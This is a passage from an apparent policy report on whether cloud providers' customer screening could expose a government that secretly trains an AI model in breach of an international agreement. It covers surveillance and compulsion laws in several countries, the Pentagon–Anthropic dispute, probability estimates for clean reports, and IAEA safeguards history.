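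The definition of a covered company has become much wider. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that one company was not an "electronic communication service provider", and an appeals court agreed the next year. The *New York Times* later reported that the company was a cloud computing data center. In April 2024 Congress extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. A company that only houses other people's servers can therefore receive a directive, even if it has no access to the customers' accounts. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, but that type is officially classified. Senator Mark Warner promised to narrow the definition, and a Senate bill would have done so, but Congress left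 the change out of the final legislation that year.

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it by ten days, then by 45, and let it lapse at the end of June 12. The lapse had little effect on the companies. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that collection may continue for as long as the court's last yearly approval runs, and that a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the current approval runs until March 17, 2027. The wider definition of a provider presumably applies until then too.

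Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported that some telecommunications carriers had indicated that they might stop participating if the law expired. But in November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which relays reporting by The Intercept.

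Supporters of the program want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which was still unfinished in early December. Opponents, led by Senator Ron Wyden, want officials to get a warrant before they search the collected material for Americans' messages. This requirement would apply after the companies had handed the messages over, so the companies' duties would stay almost unchanged.

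The FBI also has permanent authority to demand records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. The letter can cover customer and billing records but not the contents of messages. If the FBI certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as damage to an investigation, the recipient may not reveal that it received the letter. Since 2015, recipients have been able to make the government justify this gag in court.

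The CLOUD Act of 2018, which is also permanent, settled a dispute over whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. A provider under US jurisdiction must produce data it controls, usually in response to a warrant, wherever the data is stored. A court can order the provider not to tell the customer. The act also allows agreements under which partner governments send requests directly to American providers. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements.

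The secrecy orders attached to these powers do limited damage to a screening scheme, because they usually hide only that an agency asked about a customer. An American cloud provider under such an order could still list the customer, and the number of chips the customer had rented, in its report to a verifier. The report would become misleading only if the government also classified the customer's contract.

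### Orders to change a product

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 goes further, because it lets the government issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep the technical means of complying with future warrants. A minister, normally the Home Secretary, issues the notice after deciding that it is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it applied itself. The company may not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. It can ask for a review, but since 2024 it has been barred from making changes during the review that would reduce its ability to help.

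In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The *Washington Post*, which revealed the order on February 7, reported that Britain wanted access to the backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple did not confirm the notice, but two weeks after the report it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would.

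Apple also took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the judges allowed publication of the parties' names and the bare fact of the claim. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users.

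Apple could resist because it had a product to protect, customers abroad and the US government's support. It could also make the dispute visible without disclosing the notice, by withdrawing a feature that millions of people could see was missing. A cloud company told to change the software that counts its customers' chip-hours couldn't alert the public this way, because the public never sees that software. But a technical capability notice would be poorly suited to requiring such a change, since it has to help carry out warrants and similar authorizations.

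A lesser-known power in the same act is closer to what a hidden AI project needs. A minister can issue a national security notice requiring a telecommunications operator to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence service do its work "more securely or more effectively". The act defines operators broadly enough to include many cloud companies. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the same secrecy applies. The government could plausibly argue that an intelligence service with more computing power works more effectively. There is no public case of a notice being used for computing capacity, so nobody outside government can say whether it has made this argument.

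Australia adopted similar powers in the Assistance and Access Act 2018. The head of an intelligence or police agency can order a provider to help in ways it already can. The Attorney-General can order it to build something new, but only if the communications minister agrees. The law covers software developers and equipment makers as well as network operators, so it could reach a chip firm with business in Australia. The government cannot demand a "systemic weakness" in a form of encryption or other protection, though critics have long complained that the definition is unclear. Unauthorized disclosure can bring five years in prison. A provider can challenge an order in the higher courts on limited legal grounds, but not on whether the order was wise.

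Australian agencies also use voluntary requests, which offer the company legal protection in return for its help. In the first annual reports on the law, police forces recorded only voluntary requests. The figures for ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, are secret.

Russia's security service can conduct surveillance without going through the provider. Under a system known as SORM, operators must install equipment that gives the service direct access to their networks. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that officers did not have to show the operator a court authorization. Such an operator could not report the surveillance to a verifier, because it does not know what the officers are looking at. India uses a more conventional method. Under section 69 of its Information Technology Act, officials can order a company to help them intercept or decrypt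 information, and a person who refuses faces up to seven years in prison.

### Laws that reach computing capacity

The American law that best fits a demand for chips is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which Congress passed to supply the Korean War. The 2023 executive order on AI used the act to make developers report large training runs, but relied only on the part that lets the government gather information. The act's main power to compel companies is in Title I.

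In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers under the Act. The government can require a company to fill government orders before anyone else's, which the Pentagon does routinely. The president can also force a capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have hardly tested it.

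A cloud provider would have trouble resisting an order for ordinary capacity. The regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, but renting out chips is the provider's normal business. If all its chips were already rented out, the government could make it displace another customer, and the act protects companies from liability for breaking other contracts to comply. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

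The act has conditions. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) that the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The act requires these findings for controls on the general distribution of a material, so a priority order for one training run might not need them. Advanced AI chips would probably meet both conditions anyway.

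On paper, the United States has a clearer peacetime claim to its companies' computing power than China has. Article 17 of China's intelligence law does not mention servers, and China's mobilization law requires a public proclamation first. The DPA can be used without a declared emergency. A House bill, which the responsible committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Even if it became law, a president could declare the necessary emergency himself, and dozens of such declarations are usually in force.

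Congress has renewed the DPA for short periods. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reports that most of the act's powers lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress later restored them. They were due to expire again a year after the lapse, but a stopgap funding law signed in early September 2026 extended them to December 11. The administration has asked for another stopgap until March 31, 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Without another extension, the government would lose its Title I powers, though it could still buy computing time like any other customer.

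The British government could requisition a data center through emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. But it must bring the regulations before Parliament, and they lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, so they would be of little use for a secret project.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government threatened to use Title I against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, but it did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,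 on February 24 and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not accept that term by that Friday.

Rozenshtein thought the outcome would depend on what Hegseth demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, both sides had respectable arguments about whether this was a new product, and the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government. Retraining Claude to remove the model's own restraints looked much more like making a new product, which the DPA does not clearly let the government demand. He compared this with the FBI's attempts to make Apple help unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not granted the power. But the FBI had relied on a general statute about court orders, and the DPA would have given the Pentagon a stronger legal basis.

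The courts never had to decide these questions. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and turned to excluding Anthropic from military supply chains. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on March 3 Hegseth formally declared the continued use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk". It also reports that the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

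Anthropic sued over two designations made under different statutes, and the courts split. On August 27 a federal district court in California set aside one, because the statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" and Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that if the government disliked a contractor's lawful restrictions, it could now punish the contractor for enforcing them. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

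The ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but does not compel Anthropic to provide it. The exclusion does not seem to have crippled the company. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February, and the appeals court noted reports of a valuation above $900 billion after the exclusion. Ant fared far worse when Chinese regulators stopped its stock market listing.

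Still, the appeals ruling could make it harder for American cloud providers to enforce an AI agreement. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the ruling's reasoning could apply to a software provider merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. To enforce an agreement, a provider must be able to cut off customers who do prohibited work. If the customer were the Pentagon, a provider that stopped a training run might be designated a supply chain risk for doing what the agreement required. Congress could protect providers in the law that put the agreement into effect, but it would have to anticipate the problem.

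The dispute also shows that a government may have little need to compel companies. By the time of Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein notes, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's conditions for unclassified uses, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, had accepted them for classified ones. A government may have little need to compel cloud providers either. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, and Amazon has run a separate cloud for top-secret work since 2014. If an American agency wanted to hide a training run, it would probably buy the computing capacity through a contract of this kind. The provider's security-cleared staff would be bound to secrecy, and the work need not appear in ordinary sales records.

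The table compares the main powers. In its third column, "altered product" includes changes to software or security.

| Power | Who issues the order | Demand it reaches | Is disclosure banned? | Can a court stop it? | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Section 702 | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence, within a yearly court approval | Data, and facilities for collecting it | Yes | Yes, the FISA court | Yahoo's challenge under an earlier law, 2007–08 |
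| US, national security letter | FBI | Customer and billing records | Usually | Yes, if the recipient objects | Nicholas Merrill, 2004–15 |
| US, warrant with CLOUD Act reach | A judge, at prosecutors' request | Data, including data stored abroad | If a court orders it | Yes | Microsoft's Irish emails led to the act |
| US, Defense Production Act | President or a department acting for him | Capacity; an altered product is doubtful | Not by the act itself, but the contract can be classified | Yes | Medical supplies in the pandemic; threat to Anthropic |
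| UK, technical capability notice | Minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Altered product, to make data available | Yes | Yes, the tribunal | Apple, 2025 |
| UK, national security notice | Minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Services and facilities, perhaps capacity | Yes | Yes, the tribunal | None public for computing capacity |
| Australia, technical capability notice | Attorney-General, with the communications minister | Altered product and technical help | Yes | On limited legal grounds | No public court case |

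### Would secret compulsion come out?

Defenders of democratic systems can argue that their governments find it much harder to keep such orders secret. Judges sometimes rule against the government, legislators can refuse to renew a law, and reporters can publish what officials want to hide. The Apple notice became public within weeks. Anthropic openly refused the defense secretary and sued him, and it is hard to imagine Alibaba doing the same to China's defense ministry. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim condemned his threat against the company the day after he made it.

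Other American cases took years to become public. Yahoo refused surveillance directives in 2007, under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. It lost in the FISA court, faced a threatened fine of $250,000 a day and complied in 2008. The government kept Yahoo's identity in the case secret until 2013. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter in 2004. He challenged it in court but could not identify himself publicly until 2010 or discuss the whole letter until 2015. For about seven years the FISA court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew of it. Most people learned how the program worked only when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked a court order in 2013.

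A large training run may take 90 days, so a verifier that waited for a lawsuit or a leak could learn of a violation long after the model was finished. The risk of eventual exposure may still deter a government that fears scandal, and a large project has more people who could leak. But a rival government has no good way to estimate how likely a leak is, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept reporting in the US press as a form of verification.

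Courts also depend on somebody bringing a case. Apple and Anthropic fought demands that would have changed their products or the rules they had set for them, which customers and employees cared about. A cloud provider renting chips to an intelligence agency at the market price has no such reason to object. Its other customers may notice a shortage of capacity, but that would hardly be suspicious in 2026. Courts would therefore probably never hear of the arrangement.

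Legislators who know about a secret program often cannot describe it publicly. In spring 2026, CyberScoop reported, Wyden told the Senate that the FISA court had found "major compliance problems" with Section 702, but the opinion was classified, so he had to press for its release. A senator who learned of a secret training run that broke an agreement would face the same restriction unless he was willing to reveal it on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects him from prosecution.

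Providers could try to get around secrecy by regularly declaring that they have received no secret orders. If a provider stopped, outsiders could infer that it had received one. Something similar happened in 2025, when Wyden's office asked Google whether it had received a British technical capability notice. According to Wyden, Google said only that it would be forbidden to disclose a notice if it had received one. Google later told reporters that it had not received any, which a company with a notice could not truthfully have said.

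US law makes this method harder to use for surveillance orders. Companies may publish the number of orders they receive only in broad bands. The lowest band starts at zero, so a company with no orders has to report the same range as one with a few hundred. An AI agreement could require governments to let providers state every month that they had supplied no unreported computing capacity. An American court might be reluctant to let the government force a company to lie in that statement, though the question is largely untested. A provider that willingly supplied unreported capacity could still lie about it.

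## Why does screening fail when the host state is the violator?

Suppose a government signs an agreement that forbids training runs above a certain size and then secretly trains a larger model. It uses a data center on its own territory, run by a provider headquartered there, so it is both the host state and the provider's home state. People who design verification methods expect this kind of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments will play a major role in AI development and that attempts to evade an agreement will come from "well-resourced state actors".

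Banks developed customer screening against a different offender, a customer whom the bank's own government wants to catch. Screening exposes a violation only if four conditions hold:

1. The provider can see the violation.
2. The provider would rather report it than stay silent.
3. The provider has a channel through which its report reaches the verifier.
4. Whoever punishes silence is somebody other than the violator.

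A government can make all four conditions hold if it wants its companies to obey the agreement, but it can also undo any of them if it is breaking the agreement itself. A single failure is usually enough to keep the violation out of the report.

### How a government can defeat each condition

A government can send the provider a customer that passes every check. The host state keeps the official registries that providers use to check companies. An intelligence agency can register a real company with real directors and a believable line of business, so there are no forged documents for the provider's compliance staff to find. The provider can see from its billing records that the company rents tens of thousands of chips, but the company can claim to be designing drugs or running a chatbot, and the provider can hardly check that claim.

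A government that rents computing under a classified contract does not have to disguise what it is doing. A few employees with security clearances know what the machines are for, but the staff who write the reports are not among them. The government can also build its own data center, and then there is no provider to screen it.

Some providers will know about the project anyway, but a secrecy order makes it a crime to report it, so a law-abiding company stays silent. How easily it can do so depends on what it normally has to report. Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of passing on all their measurements. A provider under a secrecy order would then never have to lie, because it normally sends nothing. If it had to list every large customer each month, it would have to falsify the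 list, which involves more people and leaves more traces.

The host state can also control the reporting channel. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers report suspicious activity to "oversight bodies" and that regulators inspect their customer records and usage logs. National governments or an international regulator could impose the reporting duty. If reports pass through a national regulator before reaching the verifier, the host state can delete entries from them.

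Existing AI laws offer little alternative. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that outside the EU no provider yet has a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. Brazil and Japan require public bodies to report, but to another part of the same state. According to the survey, this reporting leaves a record but "generates no external accountability". Incident reporting differs from customer screening, but an AI agreement that relied on national regulators would have the same weakness.

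Negotiators could write a direct channel for whistleblowers into the agreement. The draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the treaty's technical body run confidential reporting channels, with the option of anonymity. It voids contract terms, such as non-disclosure agreements, that would limit protected disclosures, and it makes mistreating whistleblowers a violation. This would help an employee whose company wanted to hide something. State secrets laws are harder to deal with because they are not contract terms, so each government would have to change its own criminal law to exempt these disclosures. Even then, a government planning to cheat could sign the clause and prosecute the employee for some other offense.

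Alibaba Cloud's suspension over the Log4j software flaw shows how a government can control a reporting channel without closing it. According to the South China Morning Post, a new regulation had encouraged Chinese companies to tell the government about such flaws first, but Alibaba Cloud told the software's American maintainers instead. The company later said it had not at first realized how severe the flaw was and had failed to share the information "in time", the newspaper reported. The ministry said it would reconsider the partnership after reviewing the company's corrective steps. Experts quoted in Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* called the suspension a warning to other technology companies. The penalty was mild and the flaw was not a state secret, but a Chinese compliance officer who wanted to tell a foreign body something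 would now have good reason to ask the ministry first.

Finally, the government can decline to punish the provider. If the provider's home regulator is responsible for fining it, the regulator can waive the fine or never open a case. Heim and colleagues describe a similar problem among companies. They warn that when a provider and an AI developer are the same firm or close partners, there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. Their proposed remedies include outside scrutiny, antitrust action, and making a provider's operating license depend on honest reporting. A government racing a rival in AI has the same interest in rapid progress as its national cloud company, and it also issues the license.

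### What silence costs and what a report costs

A provider that knows about a violation has to compare two costs. If it cares only about money, it will report when

chance that its silence is exposed × penalty for silence > cost of defying its government

The host state determines the cost of defiance. It usually also collects the penalty for silence, so it can cut that penalty to nothing.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents an economic model of how AI vendors respond to regulation. In the model, the pressure that a mandatory reporting channel puts on a vendor is proportional to the chance that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the scale of the enforcement that follows. A reporting duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up therefore adds little pressure. The model assumes that the regulator wants to receive the reports, but a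 host state that is hiding its own project can reduce either factor, and therefore the pressure, to zero.

As an invented example, suppose a customer rents 38,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour. The contract brings in about $164 million, which earns the provider $33 million at a 20% profit margin. Suppose also that the fine for concealing a violation is $500 million and that the provider sees a 20% chance of exposure. If the customer is a private company, staying silent has an expected cost of $100 million and reporting costs $33 million in lost profit, so the provider reports. If the customer is the host state, the provider no longer faces the $500 million fine. Reporting would still lose it $33 million, and it would also face whatever the government does to companies that reveal its secrets.

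The government can make the penalty for refusing very large. ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* reports that American officials threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day, which would have doubled every week that the company held out. Over the 90 days of a large training run, such a fine would add up to around $13 billion. A court might well have refused to enforce that sum, but Yahoo complied before the question was tested. In China the threat would come more from regulators than from fines.

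Often the government will not need to threaten anyone, because it can pay the market price like any other customer.

Foreign governments could try to restore a penalty for failing to report violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using reports to decide who is to blame for a violation. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation before an international verifier does. If the verifier finds one that nobody reported, that could suggest that whoever was required to report it was complicit. Other countries could then sanction the provider or take their business elsewhere, but only after some method other than screening has found the project. The verifier would also have trouble distinguishing a willing accomplice from a company under a secrecy order.

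### How much a clean report should reassure a verifier

A clean report is one in which a provider says that it has screened its customers and found no violation. It is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a violator would have been less likely to produce it. If *v* is the probability of a violation before the report arrives, and *m* is the share of violations that screening misses, then

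probability of a violation after a clean report = (*v* × *m*) ÷ (*v* × *m* + 1 − *v*)

The formula assumes no false alarms, so a compliant country always gets a clean report. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance of a violation in each of 1,000 situations, and 200 of them do involve one. If the violators are private companies and screening misses 30% of them, the verifier receives 860 clean reports, 800 of them correct and 60 wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the probability of a violation from 20% to about 7%, which is useful even though screening misses many violations.

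Suppose instead that the host state is the violator and that no provider ever reports it. All 1,000 reports are then clean, but 200 of them are wrong. After reading a clean report, the verifier should still put the probability of a violation at 20%, the same as before reading it.

Governments may sometimes fail to silence a provider. If compulsion succeeds 90% of the time, it hides 180 of the 200 violations. In the other 20 cases, the provider screens as usual and misses six. That leaves 986 clean reports, 186 of them wrong, so a clean report lowers the probability of a violation only to about 19%.

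| Violator | How often the state silences the provider | Share of violations with a clean report | Probability of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Never | 30% | 7% |
| Host state | 20% of the time | 44% | 10% |
| Host state | 50% of the time | 65% | 14% |
| Host state | 70% of the time | 79% | 16% |
| Host state | 90% of the time | 93% | 19% |
| Host state | Always | 100% | 20% |

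A clean report would lower the verifier's suspicion from 20% to 10% only if the government failed to silence its providers about four times out of five.

In practice, a verifier would not know whether to suspect a company or the government. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance that a private company is cheating and a 10% chance that the state is, and that the state always silences its providers. After a clean report, the chance of a corporate violation drops to about 3%. The chance of a state violation rises slightly, to almost 11%, because the report makes corporate cheating less likely without ruling out any state cheating. The verifier is right to be less worried overall, since the total chance of a violation has fallen to 14%, but most of the remaining risk comes from the government.

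The 30% miss rate may understate how often screening fails. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 incidents involving AI systems and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest. This is weak evidence about cloud providers, because the incidents concern AI systems in use, and the collection may omit problems that companies found and fixed quietly. But a secret training run has no users to complain about it, so if providers are as inattentive as these figures hint, few outsiders would be in a position to notice what they miss.

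The host state also has reason to let its companies keep filing clean reports. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A government that banned all reporting by its companies would therefore draw attention to itself. It does better to let them report on everyone else, which also makes the system appear to work.

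### Why more providers do not help

If one provider might miss a violation, it seems sensible to have several looking for it. Suppose a private developer splits a forbidden project among five clouds, each of which has a 30% chance of missing its part. If the five fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.24%. A clean report from all five would then bring the verifier's 20% suspicion down to less than a tenth of one percent. (Each cloud would see a smaller part of the project, so the true miss rate would probably be higher than 30%.)

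The calculation assumes that the five companies miss violations independently. If one government order silences all five, the joint miss rate is 100%. Even if such an order works only 90% of the time, five clean reports leave the probability of a violation at about 18%, compared with 19% for a single report. Before rounding, the four additional reports lower the probability by only half a percentage point.

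A state also has no reason to split its work among five providers, as private developers do to stay under a reporting threshold. It can give the whole project to one company it trusts. The other four then truthfully report no violations, but their reports contain no information about the fifth.

Screening can fail at several providers under one government even if no single order covers them all. After Yahoo lost its secret court case, American officials got the court's permission to show documents from the case to other technology companies, to persuade them to hand over customer information too, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Those companies could then see what to expect if they fought.

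Dividing information among several institutions also fails to protect users from a state that can compel all of them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that ties AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, to verified people without revealing who those people are to the businesses involved. The Ministry of Public Security holds the identities and the State Information Center holds the links to the agents, so neither alone can tell who is behind an agent. But the state can compel both, and the paper, some of whose authors work for Chinese state bodies, acknowledges that this defeats the protection. It adds that cryptographic schemes that split a secret among several holders fail in the same way if all the holders are in one jurisdiction.

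Baker and colleagues recommend combining verification methods that are "largely independent", so that each can catch what the others miss. By that standard, customer screening by five cloud providers under the same government counts as roughly one method.

### Could somebody break the silence?

The argument so far assumes that companies obey the government, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that they don't always do so. In the case Anthropic won, a California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

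Anthropic's victory had limited effect. A week later, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Anthropic then lost its case against the other designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone involved. As of mid-November, Anthropic was still challenging the ruling.

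Such resistance also matters only if the verifier learns of it. A cloud company that turns down a secret project may still be bound to secrecy, and the agency can take the project to another provider. Yahoo fought the surveillance demands for months, and no foreign government could have learned of it from Yahoo's public statements. The success rates in the table therefore depend on how often a company both refuses and tells the verifier, which must be less common than refusal alone. If half of all companies refused and one in five of those also told the verifier, the government would still succeed 90% of the time, and the verifier would be left at 19%.

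Companies with a lot of foreign business have more reason to disclose a secret state project. Suppose a provider would lose $10 billion in foreign sales if its role came out, and it estimates a 10% chance of exposure. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $1 billion, which the host state cannot waive. The government can try to offset this incentive, for example by threatening the company's license at home or promising to compensate it for lost sales. If foreign revenue lowered the chance that compulsion succeeds from 90% to 70%, which is a guess, a clean report would reduce the verifier's suspicion to about 16%.

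A government that wants to violate an agreement can choose which cloud provider to use. Baker and colleagues reason that a party trying to hide a violation will go where detection is least likely, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. By the same reasoning, screening depends on the most obedient company with enough chips, however independent the average company may be. In China, that could be one of the state-owned telecom clouds. The US government might have fewer obedient companies to choose from because the largest American clouds all sell abroad, but several of them already do classified work for the Pentagon.

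Staff on large projects can also leak information. If compulsion worked on the company 90% of the time and there were a 25% chance that an employee would tell the verifier in time, a clean report with no leak would lower the verifier's suspicion from 20% to about 15%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the chance of a leak, which would help the verifier almost as much if no screening duty existed.

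A judge or a rival ministry may oppose a state's secret order. He and colleagues argue that when a state has to compel two agencies, it leaves a procedural record in both, which a purely cryptographic split might not. Officials who see that record may object, but a foreign verifier cannot read it, and an official can block an order without anyone abroad finding out. If courts or officials exposed one in five of the orders that would otherwise have worked, the success rate of compulsion would fall from 90% to 72%, and the verifier's suspicion would fall to about 17%. Divisions inside the state can also help the violator, because a civilian regulator unaware of a military project may be more convincing than an official who has to lie.

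If all of these effects are strong, together they make a clean report somewhat more informative. If compulsion works only half the time and there is a 25% chance of a leak, a clean report would leave an 11% chance that the state is cheating, compared with 14% without the chance of a leak. Even 11% is higher than the 7% left by ordinary screening of a private company.

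## What happened elsewhere when a state controlled its own checkers?

No AI agreement has tested how often a government can silence its own cloud providers, but inspectors in other fields have faced a similar problem for decades. In nuclear safeguards, anti-doping and export control, outsiders have relied on a state for part of the checking while suspecting that it might cheat. In each field, a state defeated or blocked the check for years. Even so, these cases probably make checking look more effective than it is, because they can't include states that were never caught.

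### Nuclear accounts and Iraq's undeclared program

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes only five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other members must sign agreements accepting checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The standard text for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

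Under INFCIRC/153, each state keeps the accounts of its own uranium and plutonium. It divides its facilities into zones and records what enters and leaves each one. The IAEA has to make full use of these accounts, but it also has to verify them with measurements of its own. Inspectors can measure the material, obtain duplicates of samples and check the calibration of the plant's instruments. If the state agrees, they can install their own equipment and seals. They then calculate

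material unaccounted for = amount in the accounts − amount physically measured

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. Its accounts should show 105 kg. If inspectors measure only 104 kg, they have to ask whether measurement error could explain the missing kilogram. The system aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" in time to act. Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives that quantity as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

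The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere in the country, but it gives inspectors much narrower access. On routine inspections they may examine the records and visit only "strategic points" agreed with the state in advance. To go anywhere else they need a special inspection, which normally requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the IAEA's governing board can call on it to act. The state can also object to individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the others. A 1989 IAEA paper for its general conference described inspections as mainly meant to confirm that a facility's records were correct, so a facility with no records was largely outside the system.

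Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA and a special UN commission the right to go anywhere in the country. Their inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent most of a decade trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Its largest effort used electromagnetic separators, a method from the Second World War that most specialists considered obsolete. Iraq had built enrichment plants at undeclared sites and had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that were not on the inspectors' list.

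The material accounts did not expose this program. A defector told American officials about the separators after the war, and intelligence agencies told the inspectors where to look. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away from a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program about a week later.

In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq disclosed that it had started a crash program in 1990 to extract bomb material even from its declared fuel, between inspections. Allied bombing had interrupted the work.

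Independent measurement worked better in North Korea soon afterwards. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, and only a small amount. The IAEA analyzed samples from the plant and found evidence of several separations. The inspectors needed no help from anyone inside the program to tell that the declaration was wrong, but they could not tell how much plutonium was missing. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites it thought held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the treaty.

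The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to fill some of these gaps. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any place on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also ask to wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium at locations the state has not declared. The state may shield commercial or military secrets during a visit. If it cannot give access to an undeclared location, it must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

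The protocol has two limits that matter for an AI agreement. First, it is voluntary, and inspectors still need the host state to let them in, so its main effect is to make a refusal clearer and harder to excuse. Second, it leaves the nuclear-weapon states lightly checked. The United States and China let the IAEA inspect only civilian facilities that they offer, and the American version of the protocol lets the United States exclude anything connected with national security. To verify each other's AI projects, the two countries would have to accept much more inspection than either has accepted from the IAEA.

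### The Moscow laboratory

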